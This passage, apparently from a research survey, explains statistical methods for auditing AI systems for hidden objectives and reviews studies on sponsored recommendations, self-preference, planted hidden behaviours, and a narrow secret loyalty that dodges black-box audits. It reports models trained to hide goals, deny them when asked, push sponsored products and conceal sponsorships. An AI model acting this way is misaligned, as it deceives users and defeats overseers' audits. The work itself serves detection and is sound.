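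With error rates of 20% each, lowering the correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the predicted rate of shared false acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations within and across model families, respectively, using one method of reading the models' internal activations. The actual rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method, and it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

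These studies measured shared mistakes, not shared objectives. But models trained on similar data may also have acquired similar preferences, and a plan that reflects those preferences would not stand out from the other models' plans. Suppose a hidden objective shifts a plan's score by 4 standard deviations. A test with a 1% false alarm rate would catch this 95% of the time if the reference models were neutral. If they have half the same shift, the gap falls to 2 standard deviations and the test catches it 37% of the time. If they have all of it, the test flags the plan 1% of the time, the same rate as for a neutral plan.

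Outputs from an earlier version of the same model could serve as the neutral ensemble, since that version may predate the objective. But a new version usually differs in many ways, so a difference between their outputs might reflect greater skill or a harmless change of style. The earlier version might also have the objective already.

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, used an early version differently. Amram secretly instructed a model to want to harm its user but to act helpfully, then filtered out any answer that gave this away. The base model, the version from before its training as an assistant, calculated how probable each remaining answer would be from two kinds of assistant, one with the secret wish and one without. For each answer x, the evidence is

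log P(x | secret wish) − log P(x | ordinary assistant)

A single answer provides little evidence, but summing the values over many answers provides more. With 30 answers, the total was higher for the secretly instructed model than for an ordinary one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance when asked directly which assistant had written the answers.

Amram's method compares two explanations, whereas a rank p-value measures only how badly the neutral one fits. A comment on Yudkowsky's post shows why the difference matters. If any real optimizer would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though a random process would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. However, Amram's method requires the auditor to describe the hidden intention before testing for it.

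People can also supply alternatives, as the retired judges did in North Carolina. Human plans reflect practical knowledge that nobody wrote into the rules, and their errors are less alike than those of AI models. But hundreds of careful human plans are expensive, and the people may have used AI systems themselves. A very capable system may also produce a better plan than any of them, leaving no baseline of equal quality. People are not neutral on everything either, and their plans may contain the same prejudices that a model learned from human writing.

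### A purchasing agent

A simple invented case shows how much depends on the baseline. A company has an AI agent that orders supplies, with instructions to get the best price and delivery time. It places 200 orders and gives 75 of them to supplier X. For each order, an auditor looks for offers that were equally good by these two criteria and finds four, one of them from X. An agent that chose at random among them would give X 25% of the orders, so

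z = (75 − 200 × 0.25) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 25 / 6.12 = 4.1

A neutral agent would reach this total less than once in 10,000 audits. Betley and colleagues have a formula that expresses such an excess as a share of biased decisions:

share biased = (observed rate − neutral rate) / (1 − neutral rate)

Here it gives (0.375 − 0.25)/0.75, or one-sixth. We would expect this result from an agent that sends one order in six to X regardless and chooses neutrally the rest of the time.

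The auditor then learns that the agent could see each supplier's record of late and faulty deliveries, and that X has a very good one. The instructions didn't mention reliability, but a sensible buyer would consider it. Suppose that including it raises X's expected share to 35%. Then

z = (75 − 200 × 0.35) / √(200 × 0.35 × 0.65) = 5 / 6.75 = 0.7

The result is no longer an outlier. Even a smaller adjustment, to an expected share of 30%, would lower z to 2.3, just under the cutoff for a 1% test. The verdict therefore depends on whether the agent really used reliability and how much weight reliability deserved, and neither can be determined from the 75 orders.

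The auditor can get better evidence by rerunning the orders with the names of X and another supplier, Y, swapped and every price, delivery time and reliability record left in place. If the agent was following the records, the offers that won under X's name will still win under Y's. If it was favouring X, some orders will move to the offers that now carry X's name. This test wouldn't catch an agent that recognizes X by something else, such as its address, and it may fail if the agent can tell that it is being tested.

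The calculation also assumes 200 separate decisions. If the agent saves on shipping by choosing one supplier for every ten orders, it makes only 20 decisions. X's expected share stays the same, but the standard deviation rises from 6.12 to 19.4 orders, and z falls from 4.1 to 1.3.

### When nobody knows what the objective is

The auditor of the purchasing agent had a particular supplier in mind, but the auditor of a general-purpose AI system may suspect only that something is wrong. Looking for anything unusual doesn't work, because a written answer has so many features that some are bound to be extreme.

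Yudkowsky gives the example of 30 coin tosses. Any particular sequence has a probability of about one in a billion, and a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would explain it perfectly. But specifying the sequence takes 30 bits of information, which cancels the 30 bits of apparent optimization. An observer must use some of the evidence to infer the goal, and only the rest can show that the goal is real.

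MacDermott, Fox and colleagues face the same difficulty in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They measure how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random. For example, a mouse that can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 for cheese-seeking. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero.

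This works when the researcher names a goal that is hard to achieve by accident. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach any one of up to four target squares on a grid. Adding targets weakened the evidence that the agent was pursuing the stated goal, because more ways of behaving would succeed. But when the algorithm could search for whatever goal fitted best, the measure stayed high, because it found a narrower goal, reaching only the nearest targets, that matched the agent's route. In the extreme case, any predictable system looks perfectly directed towards doing exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little.

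More data doesn't remove the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner, the process that turns the goal into actions. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any goal, given a suitable planner. For example, three accounts fit the purchasing agent's orders equally well:

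- It wants X to prosper and plans well.
- It wants X to fail and plans as badly as possible.
- It has no goal and follows a fixed list.

Preferring the simplest account of behaviour doesn't help much. Reversing both the goal and the planner gives an account about as complex as the original, and some of the simplest accounts are degenerate, such as a planner that ignores its goal. An observer therefore has to add an assumption that behaviour alone can't justify.

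Auditors make such an assumption when they treat a high score on an outlier test as a sign that the maker wanted a high score. This is reasonable for a system that has shown competence at its stated task, since an agent that reliably finds low prices is unlikely to be trying to harm X and helping it by mistake. The theorem also doesn't prevent an auditor from establishing that an agent will keep giving X extra orders, even without knowing what the agent ultimately wants, and that may be enough to justify replacing the agent.

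Auditors who don't know the objective can name the scores in advance, but the audit will then miss any objective that nobody thought of. A longer list covers more possibilities but needs stricter cutoffs and produces more results to sort through. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes a broad search that gave agents identical tasks on behalf of people from different social groups. The search found 506 cases of bias, so many that the researchers had to ask the public which ones mattered most.

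Alternatively, the auditor can search freely through half of the outputs, choose one suspicious score, and test it on the other half. The auditor doesn't have to count how many scores the search covered, because the second half wasn't used to choose the score. Testing on only half of the outputs reduces power. An objective that would produce an average combined z of 4 over all the outputs produces only 4/√2 = 2.8 over half of them. The halves must also be independent. If both contain orders from the same long contract, a chance pattern in one half will repeat in the other.

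An auditor who has no trustworthy reference model can test a plan by making small random changes to it. Following Chikina and colleagues, the auditor starts from the agent's 200 orders, repeatedly picks one at random, and reassigns it to one of the four equally good offers. X's total drifts from 75 towards 50. On average, the excess of 25 falls to about 9 after 200 changes and almost vanishes after 1,000. If nearly all the later plans give X fewer orders, the original is a local outlier.

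These changes come from a simple rule, so they can't share the agent's preferences. But the auditor still needs a score, and there may be few ways to change a good plan without making it worse. In a tightly optimized rota, almost any swap creates overtime, so the walk either stays near its starting point or passes through worse rotas, which brings back the problem of unequal quality. Written answers are even harder, because asking another model to reword a sentence introduces that model's preferences. The resulting walk is also unlikely to satisfy detailed balance, which the p-value requires.

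### What "neutral" means

Even an auditor who knows the objective and has plenty of good alternatives still has to decide what a neutral system would do. Political questions make this especially clear. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that complete neutrality can't exist, because a position midway between left and right is still political and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, four of which appear in the table. The last column is an inference from their definitions.

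| Approximation | What the system does | What would look like an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | Any substantive answer |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presents all reasonable views | A refusal or a one-sided answer |
| Uniform neutrality | Gives similar answers whoever is asking | An answer adapted to the user's politics |
| Reflective neutrality | Gives each user answers that share the user's leaning | The same answer for everyone |

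So the same output can be ordinary under one definition and suspicious under another. Fisher and colleagues don't claim any of the eight is always best, since each has drawbacks. Refusal, for instance, treats all sides alike but can deny people information they need.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a measurable definition of neutrality. Researchers would ask people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their view. The best answer is the one with the highest approval rate that all sides share. If 80% of one side and 30% of the other approve of answer A, while 55% of each side approve of answer B, then B is more neutral. An answer that 20% of each side approve of is as balanced as B but worse.

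Stray rejects defining a neutral system as one that never changes anyone's mind, because it would have to hide good arguments. He also rejects defining it as one that states only facts, because it could still mislead by choosing which facts to include. Stray's own definition still requires the auditor to decide who the sides are and which positions have enough support to count, so a group the auditor leaves out has no influence on what is neutral.

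For an ensemble, equal approval would work best as a measure of quality. The auditor could collect answers that both sides accept at similar rates, then test whether the system's answer is unusual among them on another score, such as how favourably it describes the system's developer. This suggestion goes beyond Stray's proposal, and it would require either a survey for every answer in the ensemble or a model that reliably predicts the survey results.

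The same problem arises outside politics. Suppose that supplier X had submitted two offers for each of the 200 orders and its three competitors one each, all equally good. If neutrality means an equal chance for each supplier, X should get 25% of the orders, or 50, and its actual 75 is far too many (z = 4.1). If it means an equal chance for each offer, X should get 40%, or 80 orders, and 75 is slightly fewer than expected (z = −0.7).

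## What have audits of AI systems found by comparing outputs with a baseline?

No published audit of an AI system appears to have used the whole ensemble test, which samples many equally good outputs under the stated constraints alone, then ranks the actual output among them on a score for the suspected objective. Researchers have tried most of the parts separately. The audit with the best reference ensemble did not test for a particular objective. Audits of sponsored recommendations did, but they compared outputs with a chance rate or a matched control instead of an ensemble. Most searches for objectives not named in advance used no baseline.

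### Ranking replies against a reference model

Many companies sell access to language models that anyone can download. A company might cut costs by secretly running a compressed version, or change the model's behaviour with hidden instructions. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a way to catch this:

1. Send a prompt to the company's service and record its single reply.
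2. Run an authentic copy of the model and generate 100 replies to the same prompt.
3. Score all the replies and find where the service's reply ranks among the 100.
4. Repeat with 100 prompts and check whether the ranks are evenly spread.

If the service runs the authentic model, every rank is equally likely, as in the map test. Here, though, the auditor has 100 ranks to check instead of one.

The score measures how unexpected a reply is under the authentic model. At each step, the model ranks all possible next tokens (words or parts of words) from most to least likely. The score averages the logarithm of the rank of each token in the reply.

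Zhu and colleagues had the service use an altered model for anywhere from 0% to 100% of the prompts and averaged how often the test flagged it over that range. A test that flagged 5% of services at random would score 0.05. When the alteration was a hidden instruction to ignore the model's safeguards, the test scored between 0.86 and 0.90. It scored between 0.39 and 0.64 for heavily compressed models. For lightly compressed ones, it scored 0.05 in two cases out of three, no better than chance. On live services, it flagged one Llama model in 96% of trials at one company and 99% at another. It also flagged an authentic copy running on a different chip in 9% of trials, somewhat more than the 5% expected.

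This design has a true ensemble of equal quality and a valid rank, but the score does not measure a suspected objective. A flagged service may be using a harmless compressed model. If the authentic model has a hidden objective, the reference replies reflect it too.

An auditor could keep the design but score something else, such as how favourably a reply describes a certain brand. If ranks are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the average of 100 ranks has an expected value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.029. An average rank of 0.58 would be 2.8 standard deviations too high, which is good evidence that the service favours the brand more than the reference model does.

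Earlier tests compare two collections of outputs without ranking individual replies. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests whether a service and a reference model have the same distribution of outputs. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to psychological and linguistic features of the text. A test sensitive to any difference will also detect trivial ones. When Zhu and colleagues tried a method that compares replies character by character, it flagged one service in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. Restoring the space cut this to 21% of trials.

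### Recommendations that favour a sponsor

To tell whether an adviser favours sponsors, an auditor has to know how often a neutral adviser would recommend a sponsored product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) set this rate by randomly designating a fifth of the books in a large catalogue as sponsored. They then had 2,012 people choose a book using either a search page or a chatbot. Because the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others, people given neutral advice would choose one about 20% of the time, whatever they look for in a book.

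| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Share of choices redirected | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 3% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 9% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 52% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 44% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 26% | 9.5% |

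The third column gives the share of biased decisions, calculated with the formula from the purchasing example and a neutral rate of 20%. Most people failed to notice the persuasion, but an auditor who knew which books were sponsored would need only about 70 choices to detect it with a statistical test 95% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

The experiment has a suspected objective, a score and an exact baseline, but no ensemble of neutral alternatives for any single recommendation, so it can show only that the choices as a whole were biased. It also measures what people chose, which reflects their own tastes as well as the chatbot's advice. Auditors of a commercial chatbot face a harder problem because they can't assign sponsors at random. If companies with good products advertise more, sponsored products may deserve some of their extra recommendations.

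*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose operators had a conflict of interest with their users. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models. In one experiment, the operator's instructions told a travel assistant that the booking site had sponsorship deals with certain airlines. A user asked for help getting to Mumbai, and the assistant could offer two flights on comparable schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $700. Depending on the model, the assistant recommended the sponsored flight in 17% to 81% of trials.

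An auditor can tell which flight is the better deal without an ensemble, but a model could still recommend the wrong one through incompetence. This is unlikely, because the average rate of wrong recommendations across ten open-weight models fell from 46.9% to 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The models could evidently recognize the better flight when asked to compare.

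Maier and colleagues also found that small scoring errors can produce very wrong results. Two such errors gave figures that could each, if seen alone, have led an auditor to clear the models. The study used a language model to label each answer. In the first attempt, the labelling model ran out of space before finishing its reasoning, so every answer counted as "unclear" by default and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%. In another experiment, the labelling model was given the assistant's private reasoning along with its answer. Because the word "sponsor" appeared in that reasoning, it labelled the sponsorship as disclosed to the user, and the measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.

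When sponsors can't be assigned at random, a matched control can provide the baseline. In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) had one language model write sales messages for travel packages after being told that the platform earned a commission. A second model played the traveller and read either the sales message or a plain factual description of the same package. A fixed rule turned the traveller model's impressions into a decision to accept or reject. Across 143 pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points, or a net 11 decisions. With another model as the traveller, 8 of 270 decisions differed, and in all eight the sales message led to acceptance and the factual description to rejection. If differences were equally likely in either direction, the probability of all eight going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^8, or 0.8%.

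Liu holds the traveller and the package fixed, so neither can explain the gap. But the commission might not explain it either, since any enthusiastic message might raise acceptance more than a factual description. Messages that the same model wrote without knowing about commissions would be a better control. The figure of 7.69 points also applies only to close decisions, because Liu chose cases in which a message could change the outcome.

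### Recommendations that favour the developer

Language models may favour their own developers even when no one pays for it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models, truthfully or falsely, which model they were, and measured which companies they associated with "good". The models consistently preferred the company that matched their assigned identity. When told they were a fictional model called Kingo, they preferred the fictional company that had supposedly trained it. Because the preference reversed when only the assigned identity changed, differences between the companies can't explain it. This result concerns associations, though, and a model that has them may still give balanced product advice.

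*Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) audits models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to test whether they promote themselves when users want help choosing among competing models for tasks such as coding and mathematics. A fair baseline has to reflect how well each model does the task, since the developer's own model may be the best choice.

A raw share is hard to interpret for the same reason. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) examined 20,026 pieces of code written by language models and found that 98.60% of one model's answers to a certain kind of task used Google's services. The study measures concentration with the Gini index, which is zero when all providers are equally common. But an even split is a doubtful baseline, because competent programmers might also prefer one provider for that task.

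A low share can be just as misleading. PPC Land's *Rufus shows 5 products not 50* reports that Amazon Basics, one of Amazon's own brands, made up only 0.6% of the products Amazon's shopping assistant recommended in one sample. If that brand accounts for 0.2% of equally suitable products, the assistant recommends it three times as often as a neutral adviser would.

An ensemble also has to come from the same interface as the output under test. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, submitting each one within seconds to both the public website and the API, the connection that software developers use. On average, ChatGPT's website and API answers to the same question shared only 12.0% of the websites they displayed as sources, and Gemini's shared 14.8%. An auditor who ranks a website answer among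 alternatives sampled from the API could flag it for a difference unrelated to sponsorship.

The recommended products also often changed when the researchers repeated a question, so a single answer is weak evidence of what a system usually recommends. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked each question three times, which was enough to reveal this variation but would be far too few for a rank test, because with one answer under test and two alternatives, the smallest possible p-value is one-third.

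### Searching for an unknown objective

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, reports the results of a game that tested whether auditors could find a model's objective without knowing what to look for. The model did whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. Reward models are AI systems that grade a language model's answers during training. The researchers taught the model about 52 fictional errors that reward models make, such as giving high grades to any recipe containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, and it went on to exploit the other five as well. This is good evidence of a general objective, since a model that had only learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to exploit the other five errors.

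Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. After an open investigation, each team received one example of the model's odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and find the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the team without access failed.

The teams had no neutral ensemble, but chocolate in a sushi recipe is easy to notice without one. If they had scored recipes by whether they contained chocolate, the sushi recipe would probably have been an outlier among recipes from an ordinary model. But repeating this for every odd behaviour would at best have produced 52 outliers, without the explanation that connected them.

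Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, promoting itself or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They varied how they taught the behaviour and how thoroughly they trained the model not to admit it. The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour. The table shows some of the results.

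| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | The model continues raw text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User turns, automated | The model writes the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Reply openings, automated | The auditor supplies the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri | The agent reads transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
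| Honesty steering | The auditor alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

All of these tools except honesty steering rely on outputs alone, although most of them aren't available in an ordinary chat window. In the three automated versions, another AI model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, those tools did no better than ordinary chat.

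These success rates measure power, but the audit has no matching false alarm rate because every model in it had a hidden behaviour. An agent that always reported ten suspicious things would do well here but be useless on an honest model. The agent also had no unmodified Llama model for comparison, though it sometimes made a comparison of its own. For example, one hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When a tool had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users who said they worked there, and the agent then checked how the model treated people from other AI companies. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on models with the weaker training against admitting it, but it rarely did so through ordinary chat.

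A clean version of the suspect model would be an excellent baseline. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) gave auditors pairs of similar models, one of which had an undesired behaviour. In the first of six rounds, the tampered model was an image classifier that labelled any picture with a small red triangle as a truck. One method compared how badly each model performed on slightly altered images. It picked the tampered model 82% of the time, and 100% of the time when given a hint, but it could not reconstruct the triangle. Another method was right for 11 of 15 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

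The rounds with language models were harder, and the researchers concluded that auditors needed some hint about the behaviour. In one round, the tampered model had learned to promote Tide, a laundry detergent, in relevant conversations. The auditors noticed this when the model responded to suitable prompts by inventing companies with Tide-themed names. The paired design gave auditors a close reference model, but they mostly compared the two models informally instead of ranking one model's outputs within an ensemble of the other's. Outside a game, auditors may have no way to know that the reference model is clean.

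Davidson and Ravi (2025), in *Searching for Unfairness in Algorithms' Outputs*, present a framework for finding unfairness in the output of any algorithm that assigns people or things to categories. It can find intersectional unfairness, which affects a combination of groups such as older women, without the user specifying which combination to check. They found extensive unfairness in the outputs of algorithms designed to be fair, and some of these algorithms increased intersectional unfairness.

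Such a search can cover objectives the auditor would not have thought of, but it tries many scores at once. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 180 groups defined by two characteristics each. If each group had a 5% chance of looking unfairly treated by luck, a neutral allocation would appear to mistreat nine of them on average. The correction for multiple scores on a map would also work here if the auditor had an ensemble of neutral allocations to search in the same way.

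### A loyalty with narrow conditions

Even a clear baseline is of little use if the auditor never sees the conditions under which the objective matters. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) define a secret loyalty as a shift from a baseline distribution that makes a model more likely, under a private condition, to produce outputs favouring a certain person or group. They created models of three sizes that encouraged extreme acts in support of one politician, but only when users already held extreme views that would help that politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of those that didn't, and at most 1% of those about someone else.

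The researchers first tried five ways of questioning the models, with 30 replies for each. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name detected nothing, even when they knew the condition. Once they knew the name, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and the method.

Sampling more ordinary conversations would not solve the problem quickly. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 meets the condition, and the loyalty then appears 70% of the time. An auditor who reads 1,000 random conversations has about a 50% chance of seeing no answer that shows the loyalty. The few such answers that appear would hardly change the average score.

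Knowing both the name and the condition made the behaviour easier to elicit, but it also led to false positives. Petri, the automated auditor, drew loyal-looking answers from the smallest trained model in 8 of 20 conversations and from the untouched version of that model in 14 of 20. On these results alone, the untouched model would have looked more suspicious than the disloyal one. Apparently, a small model may go along with an extreme request without being loyal to anyone.

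A better control changes the politician and leaves everything else the same. When Lamerton and Roger asked the medium-sized model about the politician it was meant to favor, 18% of its answers revealed the loyalty, compared with 4% to 8% for each of four alternatives. This comparison has a suspected objective, a relevant score and a baseline from the same model, but only because the auditor already knows what to test. Checking 100 politicians under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations.

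### Outputs, training data and internals

Inspecting the training data helped where questioning had failed. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate how concerning each conversation was in random samples of 100 from the training data. When 12.5% of the data promoted the loyalty, five of the seven highest-rated conversations came from that part. When 3.125% did, one of the three highest-rated conversations came from it. The model probably missed more than half of the harmful examples, since a sample of 100 should contain about 12 in the first case and three in the second. Finding one is still enough to prompt an investigation. However, Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could make harmful training data look innocent.

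The best team in Anthropic's game also found the answer in the training data, after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The researchers later found that an ordinary search of the data for text about concerning AI behaviour worked equally well. They caution that in a real case, there may be no small part of the data that explains what is wrong.

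The internal features were more useful when the auditor started from an odd output. When the researchers searched the training data using an omelette recipe that contained chocolate, they found only more recipes. But features related to reward model errors were active while the model was writing such a recipe. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate. This is stronger evidence of why the model produced an output than any rank in an ensemble can provide.

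Tools that examine a model's internals did less well in AuditBench. Among models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, five such tools raised the average success rate on the easiest ones from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained most thoroughly not to admit their behaviour, the tools slightly worsened the agent's performance. In the Tide round of Balappanawar and colleagues' game, most attempts to use the model's internals found nothing useful.

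The best AuditBench results came from examining models' outputs, but success depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. Automated text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest models, which were trained on documents describing their behaviour and could reproduce parts of them. The hardest models were trained on example conversations and had the most thorough training against confessing. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

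To check that the training had worked, Sheshadri and colleagues tested every model in 50 scenarios designed around its hidden behaviour. All 56 models, including the hardest to audit, showed the behaviour more strongly than the untouched Llama model did. Outputs alone were enough to reveal the difference with the right score, prompts and a clean baseline, but the agent had to work out what to look for.
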